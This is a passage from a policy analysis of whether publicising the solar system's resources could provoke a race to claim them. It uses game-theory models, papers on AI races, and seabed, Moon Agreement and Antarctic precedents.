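MacAskill's observation still fits American officials. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, welcomed the million satellites because they would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence", as Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Carr treats space as a place to put computers that help the United States win a race on Earth. The December summit is a better test of the observation, because it brought together people who work on AI and space. Bajraktari's summary covers anti-satellite weapons, refuelling in orbit, China's control of gallium and the state of American launch sites. He expects AI to speed up commercial activity in space and help with tasks such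 as collision avoidance. He does not mention self-replicating machines or the possibility of a permanent lead in space.

This silence is weak evidence, since a summary leaves things out and governments may have secret studies. But it carries some weight here because the speakers had a motive to make the prize sound large. Duffy wanted to justify a reactor, and the Special Competitive Studies Project wants a funded national space strategy. People in that position usually name the largest prize they think their audience will believe. Duffy and the project named a crater with ice in it and a trillion-dollar market, which suggests that the solar system either had not occurred to them or seemed too far-fetched to help.

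People in Washington commonly discuss the contest for the Moon, and China's space programme has been familiar with it for years. Only a few researchers and, in looser terms, SpaceX commonly discuss AI-driven growth across the solar system. There is too little evidence to say whether Chinese planners have considered such growth, but they can read SpaceX's public filings, in which the company describes its long-term ambitions.

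An advocate who described the Sun's output would tell SpaceX nothing new, but a worked example of how fast a head start could compound might be more informative. Officials in Washington already accept that whoever arrives first can keep others out. The new idea for them would be that the same logic might one day apply to nearly all the energy and material in the solar system, and that AI might bring that day much closer.

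### What a hurried actor could take today

If publicity set off a rush tomorrow, no state or company could seize the solar system, because the machines needed to do so do not exist, but they could take smaller things.

Lunar sites are the clearest case. Only a limited amount of ground has both ice and long hours of sunlight, and Duffy's directive shows how a single installation might reserve some of it. The treaty does not specify how much room a reactor may occupy, so the first operator would have considerable influence over that. But NASA cannot use such a site until it has a working reactor and a lander that can carry up to 15 tonnes.

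A company can take a place in orbit much sooner, because it can apply for a license before it launches anything. SpaceX asked the FCC to consider its million satellites separately from competitors' applications, which the agency usually weighs together. It also asked the FCC to waive the launch deadlines and the bond that companies normally post. Such deadlines exist to stop a company from holding unused frequencies that others want. The FCC did set deadlines, but generous ones. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by November 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, so a single satellite would satisfy the schedule for nearly nine years.

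The licence gives SpaceX less than this might suggest. Its satellites will communicate mainly by laser, and SpaceX applied to use its radio frequencies without protection from interference. It asked for altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres and got 500 to 1,002, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). An American licence also doesn't stop a Chinese operator from using the same altitudes.

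If SpaceX does exclude others, it will do so by crowding orbits with its satellites, which would be 70 to 75 metres across. Many would compete for the orbits that follow the line between day and night, where the Sun always shines. Smith counts nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, five of them American, and so far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's. Later companies would have to find room among the satellites already there and steer around them. In 2025, Starlink satellites made more than 1,000 automatic manoeuvres a day to avoid collisions.

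An operator has to keep launching to hold such a position, or its computers will soon be outdated. The Next Web notes that AI chips fall behind newer designs every two or three years, and that replacing them in orbit takes a new launch or a servicing mission. Launch capacity, where SpaceX already leads, is therefore worth more than any particular orbit. States can also try to expand launch capacity quickly by paying for rockets and enlarging launch sites, which Bajraktari describes as already under strain in the United States.

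An actor can also gain an early advantage by shaping the rules. The United States and a few other countries already let their companies own what they extract in space, and 70 countries had signed the Artemis Accords by July 2026. The Space Review's essay openly recommends using domestic laws and agreements among friendly states to settle what the treaty leaves unclear, arguing that today's rules decide whose interests space will serve later. The FCC also set a precedent by licensing a million satellites while holding that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society complained that no other licensing agency could consider those effects. A permissive rule takes few resources to make, and it could still be in force when somebody builds machines able to exploit it.

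By contrast, no one can yet seize Mercury, most of the asteroids, the sunlight close to the Sun or anything around other stars. A government that broke the Outer Space Treaty and claimed Mercury on paper could not hold it. Holding any of these resources would require working industry there, and holding much of them would require industry that could copy itself. An alarmed government could only prepare, by funding rockets, robots, reactors and AI, and by keeping space law permissive. Some of that preparation would give it a real head start, but much of it is already under way for other reasons, which limits how much publicity could add.

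This supports part of Ben Harack's defence of his asteroid poster, that it is safer to speak before established space forces and industries can fight regulation. There is less to grab now than there will be later. But he was writing in 2019, the year the United States founded its Space Force, and the space industry has grown since then. SpaceX now operates about three quarters of all active satellites that can manoeuvre. An advocate who speaks now is still early relative to the technology, but the companies that would oppose the rules may already be established.

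## How news of a prize can turn restraint into a race

News of a prize does harm only if it changes what somebody does. Before acting on such news, a government that had never thought about the solar system's resources would have to take the idea seriously, believe that a head start could last, and find a way to get one. Greed might then be enough to make it race. A government that would rather not race could still do so out of fear if it expected a rival to draw the same conclusions. Research on arms races and AI races suggests how this might happen and what could stop it.

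### Where the chain can break

Publicity has no effect on people who dismiss the idea as science fiction or who, like SpaceX, already have it. Others may accept that the prize is huge but doubt that going first would secure it.

Moving first in space is not always an advantage, though military planners often talk as if it obviously were. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a RAND report, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas distinguish four ways an actor can move first: investing in a new capability, revealing one it has kept secret, manoeuvring into position, or using a weapon. In each case, they argue, planners should ask whether moving first would leave them better off than waiting, rather than whether it would put them ahead of a rival, since a country can be ahead without having gained anything by hurrying.

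Investing first often gives only a temporary advantage. The United States built the satellite navigation system GPS, and adversaries learned to jam it at much lower cost. It revealed its stealth aircraft in 1980, and China and Russia have since developed similar capabilities. Rivals can learn from a visible first move what to copy or counter, so moving second is sometimes better. A space grab would begin as a similar investment, and rivals could catch up unless the first mover's industry doubled too fast for them to respond.

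Fear that others will race can start a race that nobody wants. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains this with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer stag, so nobody has a reason to leave unless he suspects that someone else will. Game theorists also call this an assurance game, because each hunter only needs to be sure that the others will stay. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices his suspicions makes the others fear that he will leave, so they become more likely to leave too. An advocate who warns that some country will seize the solar system could have the same effect, even if no country had planned to.

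For now, an alarmed government could only prepare, but its preparations could alarm others. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. If a government enlarges its launch sites to avoid being shut out of space, other governments would have trouble telling whether it plans to shut them out. Rivals may also react before a new system works. McClintock and colleagues note that the United States believed a Soviet anti-satellite weapon was operational before the Soviets did, and that this belief affected American planning.

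### A model with two players

A simple model, devised for this report, shows when news of the prize could lead cautious actors to race. Two equal actors can each hold back or grab. If both hold back, they split a prize worth V equally. Grabbing lowers an actor's payoff by c. An actor that grabs alone secures the whole prize with probability q, and otherwise the two still split it equally. If both grab, they also split the prize, and each ends up with V/2 − c.

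An actor that grabs alone has a chance q of getting the other half of the prize, so grabbing is worthwhile when qV/2 > c. Answering a rival's grab is worthwhile under the same condition, because an actor that holds back would lose its own half with probability q.

With V = 100 and c = 10, grabbing becomes the better choice when q exceeds 0.2. Whatever the other does, each actor does better by holding at q = 0.1 and by grabbing at q = 0.4. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma, because both actors grab and end up with 40 each instead of the 50 each would get if both held.

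| Case | Each, if both hold | The grabber, if only one grabs | The holder, if only one grabs | Each, if both grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| q = 0.4 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| q = 0.4, with a penalty of 15 for grabbing alone | 50 | 45 | 30 | 40 |
| q = 0.1, with an extra loss of 100 for a holder who is shut out | 50 | 45 | 35 | 40 |

A penalty can make restraint stable again. Suppose a lone grabber loses 15 through sanctions, but nobody imposes sanctions if both grab. Grabbing alone is now worth 45, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. But an actor that expects its rival to grab still does better by grabbing too, which yields 40 rather than 30. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and each actor should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will.

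Beliefs about the rival matter only in this kind of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an actor grabs no matter how trustworthy its rival seems, so reassurance doesn't help unless a penalty or something else changes the payoffs.

Planners can also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both built, and it recommended building. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

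### How the message changes the payoffs

The message that the first to start may keep the prize raises q, or at least people's estimate of it. In the example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 is enough to turn restraint into a race. A higher q also makes the penalty less effective. An actor that believes q is 0.3 will hold back if it is at least one-third sure that its rival will too. At 0.4 it needs to be two-thirds sure, and at 0.5 it needs to be certain. Above 0.5, a penalty of 15 no longer works.

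A false belief about q can do harm, just as a false forecast can. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will give any country a decisive advantage, but argue that rivals might attack to prevent such an advantage if they think it is coming.

Claims about the size of the prize raise V. If actors value the prize in proportion to its size, doubling V halves the q at which grabbing becomes worthwhile, from 0.2 to 0.1. For a prize trillions of times larger than today's economy, even a tiny chance of keeping it would justify an enormous effort. *The IAEA Solution* similarly finds, in a model of technology races, that rivals can avoid racing under fewer conditions when the rewards for winning are high.

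Few governments are likely to value a prize a trillion times as much because it is a trillion times larger. If an actor values each doubling of its resources equally, winning the whole prize rather than half of it is worth one doubling, however large the prize is. Learning that the prize is larger therefore gives that actor no more reason to try for all of it instead of half.

Talk of the Sun's output might still make an actor more afraid of being left out, without making it greedier. An actor shut out of half of a prize a trillion times as large as everything it owns misses about 39 doublings of its wealth. If the prize were a thousand times larger, it would miss about ten more.

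States may also care about rank, which keeps its value as everyone gets richer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus a weighted share of a rival's. If each actor in the two-player model counted its rival's gain as an equal loss to itself, grabbing would be worthwhile when q exceeded 0.1 rather than 0.2.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also a RAND paper, shows why the division of the prize can matter more than its size. In its model, two countries choose whether to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Speeding up improves a country's chance of finishing first but creates a risk for both countries. A country gains from speeding up when the difference between the rewards for first and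 second place, multiplied by the improvement in its chance of finishing first, exceeds the expected harm from the shared risk. Raising both rewards by the same amount does not affect this choice, but widening the gap between them can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace of development and earn ordinary returns each round until AGI arrives. If racing disrupts those returns, restraint is easier to sustain when the prize is distant. Suppose racing adds 10 to a country's expected payoff when AGI arrives, after subtracting the shared cost, but loses it 1 in every round before then. Mutual restraint is then stable only if the chance that AGI arrives in any given round is below about 9%. If the same reasoning applies to space, convincing governments that the decisive moment is close could undermine restraint even if they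 valued the prize no more than before.

### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, an actor that is shut out loses half a prize. A state might also fear that a rival who owned the solar system would dominate it on Earth. The last row of the table adds a loss of 100 if this happens. At q = 0.1, holding back was previously best whatever the rival did. With the added loss, an actor should grab if its rival does, and should hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will. Fear therefore makes the situation dangerous, even though an actor still wouldn't benefit from grabbing if its rival held back.

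Reducing the harm to the loser can undo this. If the extra loss were 40 instead of 100, holding would again be best whatever the rival did. Forethought proposes protecting national sovereignty after AGI partly so that other countries feel less need to race. Jervis argues more generally that states that can survive being cheated can safely wait to see what others do.

Restraint is harder with more players. With five equal actors, each can expect only a fifth of the prize under sharing, so a lone grabber has more to gain, and grabbing becomes the better choice once q exceeds 0.125. Trust is also harder. If an actor is 90% sure that each of its four rivals will hold back, and their choices are independent, the chance that all four will do so is only about 66%.

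Companies make it even harder to treat each state as a single player. A firm that would get nothing if governments divided the prize among themselves gives up no share by trying to grab it. With the same prize and cost, the firm therefore gains from trying once q passes 0.1. The sanctions might fall mainly on its government, which the Outer Space Treaty makes responsible for what the firm does in space. Politicians, too, may care more about the next election than about a prize their successors would collect.

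Foreign governments may not distinguish between a company's plans and its government's. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a system from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers repeatedly treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. If Chinese officials interpret SpaceX's talk about civilisations that use all of a star's energy in the same way, it could alarm them, whatever Washington intended.

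The cost c is also misleading, because no actor can incur it yet. For now, an actor can only improve its starting position, which costs much less. Preparation that costs 1 instead of 10 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an eventual lock-in by more than two percentage points.

Slow preparation gives others time to notice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models agreements to limit AI, and in its model the first violator's chance of winning depends heavily on how fast others detect the violation. If detection is fast, that chance may be close to even. Large launch campaigns are hard to hide, which should keep the first mover's chance of winning (q) down as long as rivals can respond.

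Penalties may stop deterring people just when they are most needed. Patell and Guest warn that sums that seem large today could seem trivial after AI has made a country vastly richer. A fine or trade embargo that would deter a space company now might mean little to the owner of a Dyson swarm. Leaders can also change their minds once domination becomes possible, so even a sincere promise made today may not reassure anyone for long.

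### What models of AI races show about information

An influential early model of an AI race seems to support the worry about publicity, because giving the teams more information makes disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

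A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues vary what the teams know about one another's capabilities. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster in their model is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Halving the enmity when both capabilities are known lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. Going from two teams to five when no capabilities are known raises the risk from zero to 60%.

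None of this information is about the prize, whose value the teams in the model already know, so critics of publicity can't cite the paper as proof that describing the prize is dangerous. The paper does support a narrower concern, that a team that hears the winner may keep everything has more reason to dread a rival's victory. That dread amounts to higher enmity, which increases the risk in all three cases.

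*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changed the earlier result about information, using a model in which luck plays a part and the stronger side doesn't always win. It found that making capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each side to know only its own. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut back on safety. Public information is more dangerous only when a small lead nearly decides the race, which is the kind of race advocates fear in space.

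Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a better idea of how much the winner's advantage matters. They ask when two states would both pause work on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, if racing carried a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under the paper's formulas, if the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable only if losing control of the AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, that threshold drops to about 0.8.

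The figure also falls to about 0.8 when uncertainty about the technology doubles but the winner still takes everything. Roussel and colleagues explain that racing is less attractive when neither side can be sure that success is possible. Doubts about Dyson swarms may restrain states in the same way, which gives some support to Stone's decision not to publish a model that might remove those doubts.

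The model also produces cases in which the leader would pause but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This resembles Stone's fear that a trailing country might turn to space. But in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Whether awareness could prevent a race

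In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that awareness of the stakes should stop states from racing. They are responding to the view that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. That view assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know what is at stake and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument but conclude that racing would be self-defeating.

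If China knew that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack the project or steal its research before the work was finished. If China had not noticed what superintelligence could do, the United States could avoid this danger, but it would also have no Chinese project to race against. An AI able to defeat the strongest armies would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could gain enough power to end American democracy.

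Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even far from perfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

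In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rational players race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because coming second would be worse still. Voluntary pauses would achieve little, according to the paper, because they don't change the payoffs. This analysis and Katzke and Futerman's differ over whether a state would still want to race if it trusted its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman's answer depends on racing being extremely dangerous even for the winner.

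Racing to claim space might be less self-defeating than racing to build superintelligence, and so more tempting. A Dyson swarm could not turn against its builders as a superintelligence might, unless the AI running it did so. A company that expanded peacefully and legally would also give other states less reason to risk a war. Rivals could still attack launch sites, though, and an owner of the Sun's energy could threaten freedom at home as well as abroad.

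Katzke and Futerman also leave out greed, since they assume that states care about survival rather than expansion. Fear alone can still make a state act. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of superintelligence if it built it, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead.

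The argument that awareness prevents a race depends on leaders understanding the dangers of racing as well as the value of winning. An official who hears about the prize in space, but not about how rivals might respond to an attempt to claim it, lacks that reason to hold back.

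## What happened when the riches of the seabed and the Moon were advertised

In the decades after the Second World War, governments argued over who should own the minerals of the deep seabed and the Moon. Nobody could mine either yet, but enthusiasts said they held enormous wealth, and some diplomats wanted rules for sharing it before mining began. Governments handled a similar problem in Antarctica differently. These are the closest precedents for advertising the riches of the solar system, although none involved industry that could copy itself.

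### Oil under the continental shelf

Until 1945 most coastal countries controlled only a narrow belt of water, often three miles wide, and everyone was free to use the sea beyond it. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the oil and minerals of the American continental shelf, the shallow underwater edge of the continent, in *Presidential Proclamation No. 2667*. He wrote that experts believed many parts of the shelf held such resources, and that extracting them was already practical or soon would be. Truman argued that the coastal country should control them because the shelf was an extension of its land, an oilfield on land might extend under the sea, and the country would have to watch activities off its coast for its own protection.

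Other countries soon made claims too, some much larger. In 1947 Chile and Peru each claimed 200 miles of sea, though they have little continental shelf and cared more about whales and fish than oil. *Truman proclamations* (Dunlap, 2021) describes a chain reaction of claims around the world. The Maltese diplomat Arvid Pardo wrote more harshly in *Before and After* (Pardo, 1983) that the United States had "deliberately destroyed the crumbling dam" that had held such claims back.

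Truman's announcement contained news about resources, but Chile and Peru already knew about their fish. They learned from it that a great power could extend its control over the sea with almost no opposition. Truman also made no proposal for sharing the resources. The episode is therefore better evidence about what happens when a powerful state acts than about what happens when someone describes valuable resources.

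In 1958 governments wrote the new practice into a convention. It gave coastal states the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper if they could exploit it, so better technology would enlarge a country's territory. By the mid-1960s the United States was leasing tracts well below 200 metres, and the countries around the North Sea had divided its seabed among themselves after companies found gas there.

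### Mero's nodules and Pardo's speech

Beyond the shelf, parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. A British expedition dredged them up in the 1870s, but few people saw them as a source of metal until John Mero published *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* in 1965. Mero thought companies could mine and process nodules for $28.50 a ton and sell the metal for $40 to $100. *Deep-Ocean Mineral Deposits* (Lusty and Murton, 2018) credits him with sparking considerable interest by predicting an essentially endless supply.

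Pardo presented Mero's figures to the United Nations on 1 November 1967. According to the meeting record, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he told delegates that nodules in the Pacific alone held enough nickel to last 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, and enough cobalt for 200,000. He called commercial exploitation of the ocean floor "imminent" and predicted a scramble for it greater than the colonial scramble for Asia and Africa. He warned that some countries might seek "near-unbreakable world dominance" by controlling the seabed. Stone and others now make a very similar argument about space.

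Pardo also told delegates how a grab might work. He cited a Japanese jurist, Shigeru Oda, who read the 1958 convention as dividing the whole ocean floor among coastal states. On that reading, Pardo pointed out, the owners of tiny islands such as Clipperton could claim millions of square miles. He then described nuclear missiles on the seabed and sensors that could track submarines. He said he would have preferred to avoid military matters, "but my silence would not prevent security considerations from weighing heavily". In other words, he thought the major powers were already well aware of these considerations.

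He tried to make a grab look unattractive. He called it an utter illusion that poorer coastal states could gain from dividing up the ocean floor, because richer countries would not respect the boundaries of an area that its owner had no means of exploiting. He told the major powers that any military advantage would be temporary, since a rival could defeat underwater sensors by filling the sea with noise. His remedy was to declare the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and to set up an international agency to manage it.

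Pardo read out the objections of an American congressman, who saw no urgency in the matter and thought that new legal barriers would discourage investment before anyone had developed the resources.

### How the figures held up

The congressman was right about the timing. CleanTechnica's *Seabed Mining Meets Reality* (2025) quotes an ocean campaigner who said there was still no commercial-scale deep-sea mining anywhere, 58 years after Pardo's speech. Glasby, in *Treasures from the abyss*, writes that more than 20 mining companies joined early efforts to evaluate nodules and develop equipment, at a cost of up to $250 million. He blames their failure on falling metal prices, onerous terms in the UN's new law of the sea, and too much optimism about the business.

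Mero's estimates of the metal were also very high. He put the nickel in Pacific nodules at 14.7 billion tons. Lusty and Murton report an estimate of 280 million tonnes of nickel in the Clarion–Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, which is the richest known area for nickel and copper. The zone covers at least 4 million of the roughly 51 million square kilometres worldwide that geologists consider promising for nodules. If that whole area were as rich as the zone, it would hold at most about 3.6 billion tonnes of nickel, a quarter of what Mero expected in the Pacific alone.

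The claim that nodules grow faster than people could use them was even further off. Glasby gives a growth rate of 1–2 millimetres per million years for nodules that form directly from seawater. If the oceans held a trillion tonnes of nodules, each five centimetres across and growing at that rate, they would gain roughly 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year. A single commercial mine would need about 3 million tonnes a year. Nodules that form in other ways grow faster, but not nearly fast enough to make the claim true.

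Pardo's comparison with land was misleading too. He said known reserves of copper on land would last only 40 years. Reserves are the deposits that miners can currently extract at a profit, so they grow as prices rise, technology improves and geologists find more. Almost 60 years later, mines on land still supply the world with copper, at several times the 1960 rate.

An official in 1967 could have checked little of this, and Pardo persuaded governments despite the errors. The errors also affected what governments negotiated. The treaty that followed contained elaborate production limits and fees for an industry that did not exist, and Pardo himself later said that its mining provisions had "little relationship to reality".

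### The rules that followed

Within two weeks of Pardo's speech, 20 delegations, including the American and Soviet ones, had asked to help draft a resolution, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1526th Meeting* (1967). Three more joined during that meeting. The Nigerian delegate repeated Pardo's warning of "incalculable dangers" from competitive appropriation and called for collective exploitation of the seabed's resources.

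In 1969 the General Assembly passed a nonbinding moratorium resolution asking countries not to exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until they had agreed on rules. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States and the Soviet Union voted against it. A year later the Assembly declared the area the common heritage of mankind, with no votes against. A conference opened in 1973 and produced the Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982.

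Agreement on weapons came sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed demilitarizing the seabed, and a 1971 treaty banned nuclear weapons there. The superpowers gave up little, because missile submarines could already hide in the open sea without a fixed base. Even so, Pardo had publicized a military use that others might have copied, and governments banned it within four years.

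Pardo probably caused much of this. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, in her introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975), said that few speeches at the General Assembly had led to as much activity. She supported his cause, but governments agreed with her. At the signing of the convention, Jamaica's foreign minister traced the whole process to Pardo's statement, as the record of the United Nations' *193rd meeting* (1982) shows. Interest in nodules was growing before he spoke, but the companies and navies that could reach the deep seabed had no reason to propose sharing it. Pardo told the countries that could not reach it what they stood to lose, and those countries had most of the votes.

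### The grabs that followed

While diplomats negotiated, more and more coastal states claimed zones of 200 miles. The 1982 convention accepted these claims, giving every coastal state control of the resources within 200 miles of its shores and sometimes of the seabed further out. Pardo estimated that perhaps 40% or more of ocean space, including the most valuable parts, had come under national control. He called this unprecedented and grossly unfair. By his account, the Pitcairn Islands, with fewer than 60 inhabitants, would control several times as much sea as West Germany.

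The timing suggests that publicity didn't cause this result, although its critics would predict it. Chile and Peru had claimed 200 miles twenty years before Pardo's speech, and he recalled that coastal claims were increasing rapidly by the mid-1960s. Coastal states mainly wanted fish and oil. The best nodule fields are mostly far beyond 200 miles, so Mero's figures gave these states little reason to claim a wider zone.

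The negotiations may still have encouraged claims. The moratorium applied only beyond national jurisdiction, and governments had not agreed where that jurisdiction ended, so a country could escape the moratorium by claiming more seabed. A country that expected a conference to fix boundaries also had reason to make its claim beforehand.

Pardo's speech also displaced a more modest plan. In 1967 the Soviet Union had proposed a conference to the United States, and the two had tentatively agreed to limit territorial waters to 12 miles and let coastal states take measures to conserve fish beyond that. The wider debate that Pardo started gave coastal states a chance to bargain for much more. But the superpowers' plan probably would not have held them back for long, since conferences in 1958 and 1960 had failed to fix a limit.

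Publicity about nodules is more clearly connected to prospecting and national mining laws. According to the Star-Advertiser, the United States had funded 40 exploratory cruises by 1970, Germany and France had launched 68 and the Soviet Union about 100. In 1974 an American company, Deepsea Ventures, asked the State Department to recognize its exclusive right to a nodule field of about 60,000 square kilometres, and the department refused. Some of the apparent progress was fake. The *Glomar Explorer* was supposedly a mining ship owned by the billionaire Howard Hughes, but the CIA had it built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

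The United States passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, and West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan had similar laws by the end of 1982. Companies wanted legal security for their investments and disliked the terms that developing countries were seeking at the UN Law of the Sea conference. Congress intended the American law as a stopgap until a treaty took effect, disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed, and barred commercial mining before 1988. In 2015 Congress took the same approach to space, granting mining rights while disclaiming sovereignty.

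No mining followed, but the United States never joined the convention, and its stopgap law is still in force. The Trump administration is now using that law to license mining in international waters outside the UN system. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects a decision on its application by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A second company cleared an early regulatory step in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September, alleging that officials illegally withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

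The United States is also opening its own waters. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that in November a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of them. That is about 19 cents an acre, far less than one would expect a near-endless supply of metal to cost.

Demand for critical minerals explains the current rush to mine the seabed better than anything Mero or Pardo said. But companies can apply for American permits to mine in international waters because Congress passed a law during the excitement over nodules. That law is still in force decades after Mero's forecast failed, and a permissive space law could also outlast the forecasts that led to it.

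### The Moon Agreement and the L5 Society

In December 1979 the General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement, which extended Pardo's idea to the Moon and the rest of the solar system. It declared their natural resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to set up an international regime to govern mining once it was about to become feasible. Members would share the benefits fairly, with special attention to developing countries and those that had done the exploring.

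The people who talked most about the riches of space opposed the Moon Treaty. The L5 Society, an American club, was founded in 1975 to promote the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plan for large space colonies built from lunar material. According to Multinational Monitor (1980), it hired a Washington lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, who had represented the Kennecott Copper Corporation during the Law of the Sea negotiations. Ratiner testified for the society before a House subcommittee and warned against signing the treaty (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*).

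United Technologies, an aerospace conglomerate, also opposed the treaty, running newspaper advertisements arguing that it would have the effect of "socializing the moon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. In *AAS Against Lunar Agreement*, Sheffield (1980), the president of the American Astronautical Society, argued that the agreement would in effect leave development beyond Earth to governments and international organizations. *Space Piracy*, an article in Reason magazine, accused the Soviet Union and its allies in the developing world of wanting a controlling share of what Western technology had made possible. The article used the size of the prize, which Pardo had given as a reason to share it, as a reason to keep others away.

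The campaign led Frank Church and Jacob Javits, two leading members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to write to the State Department to object to the treaty. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported that President Carter ordered a review in response to the growing protest. In March, L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) reported that no member of Congress had publicly supported the agreement. The State Department's legal adviser conceded in July that the United States had no chance of signing that year, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), and the country never signed.

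The society was only partly responsible, since the Soviet Union didn't sign either and had no L5 Society lobbying against the agreement. Many American opponents had also come to distrust the phrase "common heritage" during the seabed dispute. A congressman who chaired a mining committee wrote to Ratiner, praising his efforts to stop the clause from being "used against U.S. commercial interests". But the society and its allies made the agreement politically risky to support in Washington when hardly anyone there was prepared to defend it.

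This is the most worrying precedent for an advocate of space rules. Vivid descriptions of wealth in space had attracted people who hoped to build the industry themselves, and they were organized, well informed and certain that sharing would ruin it. The countries that stood to gain from sharing expected no revenue for decades and had little reason to put diplomatic effort into the agreement. No rush to the Moon followed, because nobody could mine it, but the campaign helped defeat the rules meant to govern such mining.

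### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1959 those seven and five others, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It let countries keep their existing claims but barred them from strengthening those claims or making new ones while the treaty was in force. The treaty did not cover mining, which few people expected to be profitable.

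Expectations rose in 1973, when a drilling ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea and oil prices began to soar. The treaty's members staked out no sites, and in 1977 they urged everyone to refrain from exploration and mining while they worked on rules. Everyone complied. The minerals convention they agreed on in 1988 would have allowed mining under strict conditions.

The Antarctic minerals convention never took effect. In early 1989 an Argentine ship leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. Environmental groups and the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau campaigned for a mining ban, and Australia and France, which both claimed Antarctic territory, refused to ratify the convention. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed to ban all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, but any voting member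 can call for a review from 2048.

The campaigners won by describing Antarctica as fragile rather than rich. They also had an easier task than Pardo. The treaty's members were a fairly small group that had worked together for 30 years, and they gave up little by accepting a ban, since the price of oil had collapsed in 1986 and drilling through moving ice would have been extremely expensive. Countries outside the group had heard about the possible riches. In 1983 Malaysia asked the United Nations to take up the question of Antarctica and argued that its wealth should belong to everyone. The treaty's members kept control of the negotiations, but gave voting status to India and Brazil that year and to China in 1985.

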